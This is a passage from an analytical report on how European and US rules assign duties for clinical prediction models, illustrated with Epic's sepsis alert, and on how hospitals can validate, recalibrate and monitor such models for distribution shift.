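Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the builder's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a lower-risk system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the builder did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

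Local training of the kind that Epic's version 2 allows may affect whether a European hospital counts as a deployer or a builder. If the builder plans for local training in its assessment and describes it in the instructions, a hospital that follows the procedure should remain a deployer. If the hospital's data team retrains the model on its own initiative and the retraining changes accuracy or robustness, the hospital may well become the builder. Moving the alert threshold within a range that the instructions allow looks like ordinary use. A hospital that runs an adult model on children without altering the software departs from the instructions and so risks breaching Article 26.

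The original builder then stops being the builder of that system, but still has to help. Under the 2026 amendments, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. Authorities can fine a builder that refuses. A hospital that only uses the model has no equivalent right to technical access, although it could use the same help to find out whether the model suits its patients. The law therefore gives the most useful help to hospitals that have already taken on the builder's legal burden, which few will want.

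### When the European duties start

The duties in Articles 10 to 26 were originally due to apply in full by August 2027. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and member states' slow progress in setting up the bodies that will assess systems.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
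| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices and other regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

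Lawmakers removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements but left medical devices in. A sepsis model that needs outside assessment as a medical device will therefore have to satisfy both the Act and device law from August 2028. Annex III also covers systems for triaging emergency patients, so the supplier of a triage model may have to consider the earlier date too. Until then, the EU's device rules apply, with their own requirements for instructions and surveillance after sale.

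The overlap may shrink because the new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. That power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include most of the builder's duties on data, instructions and accuracy. It does not cover Article 26, which requires the hospital to follow the instructions and monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions". The Commission could therefore replace some of the builder's duties with their equivalents in device law while leaving the hospital's duty unchanged. Patients would lose no protection if the two sets of rules are equivalent, but the hospital would have to check that instructions written under device law contain the information it needs to comply with Article 26.

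Older systems are a larger gap. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant start date. A private hospital could use a sepsis model first sold in 2027 for years without the hospital or the builder owing these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. This may include systems in public hospitals, depending on whether the hospitals count as public authorities. For other systems, the rule gives builders some reason to put off a redesign, even when shift has made one desirable.

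### Labels and model cards in the United States

In the United States, a hospital could get a builder's warnings from medical device labelling or from the disclosures required of certified record software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires device makers to give adequate directions for use. If only clinicians may order or use a device, the maker must tell them about its hazards and the precautions to take. American device law has no close equivalent of Article 26, and doctors may generally use a device in ways its label does not cover.

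Whether a sepsis alert counts as a device depends on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, and it must support a clinician's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's September 2022 guidance lists software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, as an example of a device.

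That guidance met unusually strong opposition, according to *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (McCarty, 2026), and the agency reissued it in January 2026. New guidance cannot change the statute, and a sepsis alert still fits the fourth condition poorly. A nurse who sees a score of 37 from an ensemble of decision trees cannot retrace the calculation and has little time to try. A supplier could answer that the screen shows which inputs raised the score, and that the alert only prompts the nurse to look at the patient. This fairly describes how many hospitals use such alerts. But a list of influential inputs does not show whether the model weighed them sensibly, so an urgent alert from an opaque model still looks more like a device than exempt software.

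In 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore as a device. But many of the decision-support tools inside hospital record systems fall outside the FDA's review, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a sepsis model sold with its record system comes with FDA labelling.

For tools inside the record, the more important rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that sets certification standards for record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with certified software has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", a disclosure commonly called a model card. The attributes include the tool's developer and funder,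 known risks, validation process, performance and maintenance plan. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from an association for health information professionals, adds that users must be able to read a plain-language description of the tool's intended use, out-of-scope uses, and training and test data. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

The rule covered predictive tools only when a developer supplied them as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. It did not set a minimum accuracy, so a developer could comply by disclosing a poor result. Still, a hospital that read a proper description of version 1's training data could have learned that the cases came from bills.

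ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would end the requirement. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC justified dropping the model cards partly on the ground that they had not been shown to be clinically useful. The final rule removed only 14 criteria and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. For predictive models, ONC still removed both the source attributes and the developers' risk-management duty, with effect from 28 December 2026.

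In the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that the change will help hospitals because developers with fewer requirements will have more time for their customers' specific technical needs, and easier certification will bring in more competitors. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review sent to Congress in November 2026, gives 28 December as the effective date for all but three of the rule's amendments, and 1 January 2027 for those three. The disclosure duty therefore remains in force on 6 December, about three weeks before it ends.

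According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for dropping the model cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards had always been mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, rather than for clinicians at the bedside.

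That reply is convincing, because a committee deciding whether to switch a model on needs a description of its training data, even if a nurse on a night shift does not. ONC's third reason is also weak for distribution shift. Many of these tools fall outside FDA review, and the anti-discrimination rule, which binds hospitals themselves, does not require a model to stay accurate when patients or equipment change. The argument about cost is harder to assess. The US health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all the removed criteria, so it is little help in estimating the savings from dropping model cards.

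Nonalgorithmic supports its case with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The example points to both the value and a limit of model cards. A card could have disclosed who paid for the tool and what it was for, but the reversals came to light because the government kept records of the tool in use and had to release them. Hospitals that want the old disclosures can still ask for them in their contracts, if they have the bargaining power.

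### One warning worked through

The second version of Epic's model came with a more specific warning than most. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on its scores in the first hour without a blood count, a common test that measures white cells and platelets, among other things. Both can change in sepsis, so the model lacks useful evidence without them. When Wong, Currey and colleagues applied this advice at their four health systems, it excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis encounters.

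Because of these exclusions, a builder could truthfully quote a sensitivity of 60% to two hospitals where the model catches quite different shares of all patients with sepsis. Suppose each hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year, and staff get no usable warning for the excluded patients. At the upper end of the range, 301 patients are excluded, and a threshold that catches 60% of the other 699 finds about 419, or 42% of the total. At the lower end, 98 are excluded, and catching 60% of the other 902 finds about 541, or 54% of the total.

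A hospital with a slow laboratory has several options, each with drawbacks. One is to follow the warning, ignore early scores and have nurses screen new arrivals by hand. This is safe if the hospital has enough nurses, but at some hospitals most sepsis begins in the emergency department, and the hospital may have bought the model because it could not screen everyone there.

The hospital can instead get blood counts sooner, by taking blood at triage or buying a small analyser for the emergency department. This would help patients whether or not the model works well. It also costs money, means more blood tests for people who do not need them, and may itself cause a distribution shift. At hospitals where doctors order an early count only for patients who worry them, having one is a sign of illness. If every patient gets a count on arrival, that sign disappears, and a model that had learned to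 use it would lose some accuracy.

A third course is to use the early scores with caution. This would be reckless if a missing count made the scores useless rather than slightly worse, and a hospital cannot tell which from a bare warning. Epic has results from several sites and could measure the effect of a missing count before sale, while a hospital would have to collect early scores and wait for outcomes. Local training might also help the model handle late counts, but a hospital cannot know this until it tries.

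The one-hour limit raises a further difficulty, because even this careful instruction relies on an assumption about the deployer's laboratory. At a hospital whose laboratory takes two hours, scores in the second hour will still lack the count, but staff will have no warning against relying on them. The limit may be sensible at hospitals where most counts are back within an hour, but misleading elsewhere.

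If these rules applied to a European hospital, the warning would also change the hospital's legal position. Staff who acted on early scores without a count would be violating the instructions, which Article 26 requires the hospital to prevent. The builder would have met part of its duty by disclosing the limit. But a patient who arrives with sepsis at a hospital with a slow laboratory would be no safer unless the hospital had put something in the model's place.

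### What a builder cannot write down

Epic could describe the missing blood count because it knew hospitals would sometimes run the model without one. Many shifts are harder to foresee; no builder in 2018 would have listed the COVID-19 pandemic, for example. Article 13 reflects this by covering only known and foreseeable circumstances.

Even foreseeable differences have too many combinations to test. Suppose a builder identifies ten ways in which hospitals differ, such as the make of analyser or whether doctors order cultures early, and each has two possible values. Testing them one at a time takes ten comparisons, but real shifts tend to involve several differences at once, and testing every combination takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A builder can add a general warning that performance may vary between sites, which may help it in a later dispute. But the warning is true of every hospital, so it gives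 none of them a reason to act differently.

An average accuracy figure can mislead a deployer even when it is correct. Suppose a model's true AUROC averages 0.80 across hospitals, with a standard deviation between them of 0.05, and its builder measures it accurately at 25 hospitals. The standard error of the average is 0.05/√25, or 0.01, so the builder can report a 95% confidence interval of about 0.78 to 0.82. The 95% range for a new hospital is wider, about 0.70 to 0.90, because it includes the variation between sites, but a buyer might mistake the first range for the second. Testing at 100 hospitals would halve the width of the first range and barely change the second. Epic's deterioration index had both a narrow pooled interval and a wide spread between hospitals. A builder that wants to state the accuracy a deployer "can expect", as Article 13 requires, should therefore give the results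 for each test site and describe the sites.

Some limits do not show up in the builder's own tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The same training data and method can produce many models that score equally well on test data from the same source but rely on different patterns. The researchers trained copies of a model for detecting eye disease that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records also performed similarly on the standard test, but their predictions changed by different amounts when the researchers altered the recorded times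 and laboratory tests.

One sepsis model might rely on antibiotic orders and another on falling blood pressure. If doctors at the test hospitals order antibiotics when blood pressure falls, an ordinary test will not distinguish the two models. At a hospital where doctors order antibiotics on suspicion alone, the models would give different warnings. The builder might have shipped either one without knowing there was a choice, and so could not have described the limit in its instructions. Similarly, an updated model with an unchanged AUROC can behave differently at a hospital whose patients or clinical practices differ from those in the builder's test set.

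The experiments are several years old, but they concern what a test can reveal, so a more accurate model does not by itself remove the problem. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) argues that the problem also has a benefit, because a developer with several equally accurate models can choose among them on other grounds, such as fairness. A builder could likewise train several candidates, test each on altered records and on hospitals left out of training, and sell the one whose results hold up best. This would not reveal every weakness, because the builder has to think of the alterations. But only the builder can do it, since the hospital receives a single finished model and usually has no training data.

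Builders can also use the wording of the instructions to move work to the hospital. A model whose stated purpose is "to help clinicians identify adult patients at risk of deterioration" could be used on almost any ward. In Europe, a purpose this broad ought to increase the builder's duty to train and test on varied data. In practice, it also makes it harder for a hospital to know or show that its use falls outside what the builder prepared for.

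The instruction to "validate locally" is sound, but a hospital using a sepsis model cannot follow it properly without knowing how the builder defined sepsis and set its time of onset, how it counted repeated scores, and what result should cause concern. The hospital also needs staff who can do the analysis. A builder is entitled to expect this work only if it has explained how to do it. Otherwise a small hospital has the same duty as a university hospital with a team of data scientists, and the builder can cite the instruction in its defense when the model fails.

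### When precise limits help

Instructions for use can protect the hospital as well as the builder, because some stated limits help it avoid a bad decision. Epic's end-of-life index, for example, did much worse among people with cancer than Epic's own figure suggested. If the instructions reported how the model performed in these patients, a cancer centre might choose not to buy it, or might use it only to start a conversation. This kind of limit is most useful before purchase, when the hospital can still turn the model down.

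After purchase, a stated limit helps if somebody can check the condition in time and has an alternative if it is not met. "We tested this model only with these two makes of lactate analyser" is useful because the hospital knows when it is about to replace a machine, and it can call the builder, run the old and new machines side by side, or delay the switch. "Accuracy may fall if the patient population changes" gives the hospital nothing to check or act on, because populations always change and the warning does not specify how much change matters. The builder should also state the size of the effect wherever it can measure it, since a hospital may accept a drop in AUROC of 0.02 but turn off the model if the drop is 0.20.

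When software can check the condition, a written instruction is often second best. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 14 lets a builder provide for human oversight by building measures into the system, where technically feasible, or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. A model can detect whether a blood count has arrived, so the builder could have it withhold early scores until then, or show them with a notice that the count is missing, instead of relying on a busy nurse to remember a line in a manual. Withholding scores would leave some patients without a warning, so the hospital would need another way to screen them. But it could see from the first day how many patients were affected, and decide whether to hire nurses, speed up the laboratory or buy a different model.

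## Testing and training the model at the new site

To learn how a supplied model performs on its own patients, a hospital has to run the model on their records. This is called local validation, and ideally it happens before staff see any alerts. The builder can help with software and advice, but the hospital holds nearly all the data and does most of the work.

### Mapping the inputs and running the model silently

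The work begins with mapping, or matching each model input to a field in the hospital's records. The builder knows what each input meant in the training data, and the hospital knows what its staff enter in each field. Some mapping mistakes are crude, such as confusing units. Laboratories report lactate in millimoles per litre or in milligrams per decilitre, and the second figure is about nine times the first, so reading milligrams as millimoles would make a healthy patient look gravely ill.

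Differences in how clinicians collect data are harder to spot. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined women with ovarian tumours. The field for hormonal therapy had the same name everywhere, but the share of patients recorded as using the therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, because some asked more thoroughly and they disagreed about what counted.

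The hospital also has to decide how to treat blank fields. Dutta and colleagues report that when Mass General Brigham prepared version 2 of Epic's sepsis model for its nine hospitals, it took a blank oxygen entry to mean that the patient was breathing room air. That is sensible where staff record oxygen only for patients who receive it. Elsewhere a blank may mean that nobody filled in the field, and a patient on oxygen would look healthier than they are. The model also accepts missing values, so an unmapped laboratory test may make the scores slightly worse without producing an error message. The best check is to compare each input's average, spread and share of blanks with those in the training data, but the hospital can do this only if the builder provides the training figures.

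The next step is a silent run, in which the model scores live patients but staff do not see the results. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends it as a check on performance, data integrity and workflow. Testing on past records is quicker, but it can overstate a model's performance. For example, a nurse may take a blood pressure at 8:00 and enter it at 9:30, and a careless test will give the model that reading an hour and a half early. In a live run, faults in the data feed also appear as missing scores. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues excluded 82 hospital stays because more than two hours passed between admission and the first score.

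A silent run also keeps the alerts from influencing the orders that later define a sepsis case. A hospital that already relies on an older alert can't get this benefit in full. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but their four health systems needed a working alert.

### Defining the outcome and measuring performance

Before looking at any results, the hospital should decide what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Otherwise it may choose whichever definition gives the best result. It may need both the builder's definition, to check whether the product performs as advertised, and one that fits how its staff will use the alerts. The builder can supply its own definition, but only the hospital can apply either one to its patients.

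Clinicians can find errors in the definition by reading the records behind the labels. Mass General Brigham checked its database queries against 35 randomly chosen patient records. A hospital copying this should deliberately include some patients it has labelled as septic, because at a sepsis rate of 2.9%, a random sample of 35 would contain only about one.

The hospital then measures discrimination, usually with the AUROC, and calibration, with the observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration slope. The ratio is the number of cases that occurred divided by the number the model predicted, so a ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk. The slope is 1 when predictions are suitably spread out and below 1 when they are too extreme, meaning that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low.

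Skipping calibration is a common mistake. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues find that calibration varies more between places and over time than discrimination does. They cite a test of EuroSCORE, a model of deaths after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital tracking only the AUROC would have missed the model's worsening calibration. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, which lowered the observed-to-expected ratio from 0.73 to 0.37.

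Epic's second version has its own calibration problem. Its scores run from 0 to 100 and look like percentages, but at Mass General Brigham a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Treating scores as probabilities gave an average error of five percentage points under the definition used in training. That is a large error given that only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis.

### How many patients a test needs

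Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a sensitivity of about 0.60 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for a proportion gives the number of sepsis cases:

n = 1.96² × 0.60 × (1 − 0.60) / 0.05² ≈ 369.

The number of encounters needed to collect 369 sepsis cases depends on how common sepsis is. At 7.1%, the highest rate among the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, it is about 5,200, which would take a hospital with 3,000 encounters a year a year and nine months. At 2.2%, the lowest rate, it is about 16,800, which would take the same hospital more than five and a half years.

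A test that long would be close to useless, because the hospital would probably have changed some of its equipment and staff before it ended. It might also have changed the model, since Epic replaced version 1 after four years. Using past records shortens the wait but carries the risks already described, and older records may reflect practices the hospital has abandoned.

The hospital can accept a less precise estimate. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases. At the lower sepsis rate, this hospital would need between 18 months and three years to collect that many. After one year it would have about 66 cases. If the model caught 60% of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 48% to 72%.

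False alarms are much easier to measure, because nearly all patients are free of sepsis. In one month the same hospital would see about 245 patients without sepsis, enough to estimate a specificity of 0.85 to within about 5 points. A small hospital can therefore discover quickly that an alert will give its nurses too many false alarms, but it will take far longer to discover that the alert misses half of the patients with sepsis.

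### Choosing a threshold, checking subgroups and going live

According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to the hospital. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 caught 62% of cases. At Michigan it would have caught less than 60%, and at Emory it would have raised more alarms than needed to catch 60%.

A statistical rule can suggest a threshold, but it doesn't factor in staffing. At Mass General Brigham, the score that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9. It caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals, and roughly one in nine flags was correct. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each, the alerts would take about 42 hours of nursing time a day. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best score was 18, which caught 69% of cases but still flagged more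 than a third of these patients. Only the hospital can judge whether catching these cases is worth the nursing time, and it can count the alerts during the silent run, before nurses receive any.

The same threshold can also perform very differently across groups of patients. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 raised a false alarm for 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, compared with less than 1% of those under 34. In the younger group, it caught only 35% of sepsis cases. That group had only 54 cases, so the true figure could be between about 22% and 48%, but even 48% would be poor.

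Performance estimates for small groups can look precise and still be meaningless. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found one sepsis case under the surveillance definition and reported an AUROC of 0.04, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.05. Under Sepsis-3 there was also one case, and the AUROC was 0.80. The intervals are narrow because they mostly reflect the many patients without sepsis, and neither AUROC is useful to a maternity ward. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, an audit at Stanford, handled this better by treating differences as inconclusive in subgroups with fewer than ten patients. The builder is better placed to examine such groups because it could combine results from many hospitals, if its customers share them.

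The hospital decides whether to go live. According to Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, a fixed pass mark, such as an AUROC above 0.7 or 0.8, has no scientific basis. A more useful standard would be a minimum sensitivity and a maximum number of alerts per shift, written down before the silent run starts. The hospital may also approve the model for limited use, such as only in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 was worth acting on only where a false alarm does little harm. This finding could justify a quick check by a nurse, but hardly antibiotics for every patient the model flags.

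### What a new threshold, recalibration and local training can repair

If the test results are poor, the simplest remedy is to change the alert threshold. This changes how many patients trigger an alert but not their predicted risks or ranking. For example, it can restore a workable number of alerts after prevalence shift. But if concept shift has made the ranking unreliable, every threshold will perform badly.

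Recalibration corrects the predicted risks. If p is the model's prediction and p′ the corrected one, then

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)).

The hospital estimates the intercept a and the slope b by logistic regression on its own outcomes. If the model is well calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. Under pure prevalence shift, only the intercept changes. It equals the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. For a drop in the sepsis rate from 7% to 2%, the intercept is about −1.3.

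A new slope helps when predictions are too extreme, as they often are after overfitting. With a at 0 and b at 0.5, a prediction of 80% becomes 67% and one of 5% becomes 19%. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues report an average slope of 0.50 for a model of COVID-19 deaths tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The same model's observed-to-expected ratio averaged 0.65 but could range from 0.23 to 1.89 in a new group. A builder that corrected for the average overestimate at every customer would therefore have made the predictions worse for some.

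Recalibration with a positive slope never changes how the model ranks patients, so it cannot raise the AUROC. It does nothing for a hospital that uses the model only to trigger an alert and can move the alert threshold, because moving the threshold can flag the same patients. It matters when staff read the score as a risk or compare it with a risk given in a treatment guideline.

Local training refits the model itself. It can improve predictions for kinds of patients who were rare in the builder's data and capture a changed relationship between inputs and outcome, but it needs far more data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters, which a hospital with 3,000 a year would take 83 years to collect. Smaller amounts can still help. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) cites a general deterioration model that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from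 the first few weeks of the pandemic.

| Remedy | Can repair | Cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Too many or too few alerts, if the ranking is still good | Wrong probabilities, poor ranking |
| New intercept | Wrong probabilities after prevalence shift | Extreme predictions, poor ranking |
| New intercept and slope | Wrong general level of risk and extreme predictions | Poor ranking |
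| Local training | Covariate shift towards patients the builder rarely saw, concept shift | Wrong local labels, inputs the builder left out |

Wrong labels are a particular danger in local training. If doctors at a hospital tend to recognise sepsis late in some group of patients, the hospital's records will date those cases too late, and a model trained on them will repeat the delay. Testing against the same labels would not reveal the problem.

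### Who built the model at Mass General Brigham

Epic first developed version 2 on data from three other health systems. It then fixed the model's architecture, inputs and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the number and depth of the decision trees). Mass General Brigham mapped the inputs to its own records and trained the model on adult patients from January to May 2023. It ran the trained model silently from March to August 2024, so no patient encounter appeared in both the training and test sets. Neither period included September to December, so the test did not measure how well the model performs in those months.

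Epic therefore designed the model and left the hospitals to finish it. If each of the 95 organisations using version 2 in August 2025 had trained it locally, there would have been 95 different models under one name, and Epic's own test results would not describe any of them exactly. Researchers also quote those results differently. Dutta's team gives an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 for Epic's three sites, slightly above the range that Wong's team gives.

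The arrangement deals with distribution shift quite well, since the training data come from the patients the model will serve. But it makes faults harder to trace. Poor scores might come from Epic's choice of inputs, the hospital's mapping or the hospital's labels, and neither Epic nor the hospital sees all three. In Europe, the hospital's legal status could also depend on whether the builder had planned for the training.

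A hospital could narrow down the cause of poor performance by silently running the version Tufts used, which had no local training, on the same patients. If that version does well and the locally trained one does badly, the local training is the likely cause. If both do badly, the likely causes are the mapping, the design or an unusual set of patients. The comparison would also show how much local training improves the model's performance.

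### How many hospitals test what they buy

Paige Nong's team at the University of Minnesota analysed 2,425 hospitals' 2023 answers to a national survey by the American Hospital Association. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that bought them, although buyers know less about their models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that testing was more common among hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks, a use that includes sepsis alerts.

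According to an ONC data brief on the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive models in their record systems had tested at least some of the models for accuracy, and 71% had tested most or all. Testing had improved, but unevenly.

| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of multi-hospital systems | 66% | 76% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 69% | 80% |
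| Customers of other vendors | 53% | 52% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and remote) | 59% | 59% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) puts the overall 2024 figure at 66% rather than 71%, perhaps because it also counts hospitals whose models ran outside the record system. It found that 33% did not consistently carry out any of the survey's three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch). The 2025 survey adds newer figures on use but not on testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive models that year, and 74% of those got at least some from their record vendor.

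These numbers probably overstate how well hospitals test their models. Only about half of those invited in 2024 replied, 15% of users did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and the survey did not define an adequate test. Three-quarters named more than one internal body as accountable for evaluation, which could mean careful checking or several committees each relying on the others to do it. That question did not offer the vendor as an answer.

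According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip testing for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, and a belief that testing isn't required or that the possible harm is small. Better instructions from the builder would help with the skills and perhaps with the last belief, but hospitals would still have to pay for an analyst.

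### Repeated testing and small hospitals

Youssef and colleagues want every hospital to test a model before using it and to keep testing it for as long as it is in use. They borrow the idea from software companies, which routinely monitor and update their deployed models. They argue that success at one hospital is weak evidence of success at the next, especially when a model's inputs reflect how staff deliver care as well as the patients' biology. They even suggest that external validation may not be necessary.

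The argument for testing locally is strong, and the spread of results for Epic's models supports it, but the argument for dropping external validation is much weaker. A hospital with 66 sepsis cases a year cannot establish a model's sensitivity alone, so it also needs results from elsewhere. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues agree that no model is ever permanently validated, but they propose a more workable approach, with tests at many sites to show how much performance varies, followed by a local study before use. Youssef's team objects that nobody has a validated way of measuring whether two hospitals are similar, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. That is true, but running the model silently for a few weeks would reveal many mapping faults and any excessive alerts, even at a small hospital.

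Neither paper estimates what repeated testing would cost. Much of the work, such as mapping fields and writing queries, is about the same for 3,000 encounters as for 100,000, so the burden is proportionally heavier for hospitals with fewer encounters. A hospital may also have to repeat part of the work for each new version of the model.

Shared testing could help, but examples are scarce. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes interviews with 25 health-system executives. Of these, 23 said they evaluated outside tools before use, but only 11 had a data platform or other environment for testing them. Some said it was difficult to test AI built into a vendor's platform, as Epic's sepsis model is. UPMC, the Pittsburgh health system whose research centre helped run the survey, has built a platform called Ahavi to test outside models on de-identified patient data before adopting them. An unrelated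 rural hospital would learn from these tests how a model performs on UPMC's patients rather than its own.

Belonging to a larger system can serve the same purpose. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals together had only 102 sepsis cases during the silent run, but the system's central team did the mapping, training and analysis for them. Independent hospitals could form a similar group. Six of them, each with 3,000 encounters a year and a sepsis rate of 2.2%, would together reach 369 cases in just over 11 months. The pooled sensitivity would be an average, and each hospital's estimate would still be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to distinguish a sensitivity of 55% from one of 65%, but it is enough to identify a hospital where a broken data feed had cut sensitivity to 20%.

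## Detecting shift before outcomes are known

A small hospital may need more than five years to collect enough sepsis cases to estimate a model's sensitivity precisely, but it has each patient's inputs and score almost at once. Tests that use only inputs and scores can therefore warn of a shift long before the hospital could count the missed cases. Similarly, a lender that predicts whether customers will default within 12 months must wait that long to learn whether it was right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) assesses the tests that banks run in the meantime.

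Late outcomes can make ordinary monitoring useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health model that scored 300 people a day. When outcomes arrived immediately, a monitor that tracked the model's positive predictive value raised an alarm soon after the model began to fail, but when outcomes arrived a month late, it raised none during the 33-day simulation.

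Tests that don't require outcomes compare recent patients with a reference sample. If the reference is the builder's training data, the test shows how the hospital's patients differ from those the model was trained on. If it is data from the hospital's own silent run, the test shows what has changed since then. The hospital already holds the silent-run data, but it needs the builder's help to compare its patients with the training data.

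### Testing one variable at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of a single variable, such as lactate, in two samples. For every value z, the hospital finds the share of reference patients at or below z, F_ref(z), and the same share among recent patients, F_new(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|.

If 70% of reference patients had a lactate of 2 or less and only 55% of recent patients do, D is at least 0.15. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as D by chance if nothing had changed. For categories such as sex or ward, a chi-squared test compares the counts instead.

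A hospital that tests many variables will get false alarms. With 34 independent variables and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁴, or 83%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each variable triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/34, or about 0.0015. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% each time the hospital runs the tests. If it runs them every week, it should still expect up to two or three false alarms a year.

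Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues tried this method in *AEGIS* (2026) on real sepsis data from two hospitals. They compared batches of patients from both hospitals with a reference sample from hospital A on 34 variables. They gave each batch a drift score between 0 and 1, apparently the share of variables that failed the corrected test. A score of 0.30 triggered an alarm.

| Patients per batch | AUROC of the drift score | Average score, hospital B | Hospital B batches that triggered an alarm |
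|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

No batch from hospital A triggered an alarm. With 100 patients per batch, every batch from hospital B scored higher than every batch from hospital A, but none reached 0.30. The score rises with batch size because a larger sample lets the test detect smaller differences, so an instruction to "investigate if the drift score exceeds 0.30" is incomplete without the number of patients per batch. A hospital with 3,000 encounters a year would need two months to collect 500 patients, which is slow but much faster than waiting for outcomes.

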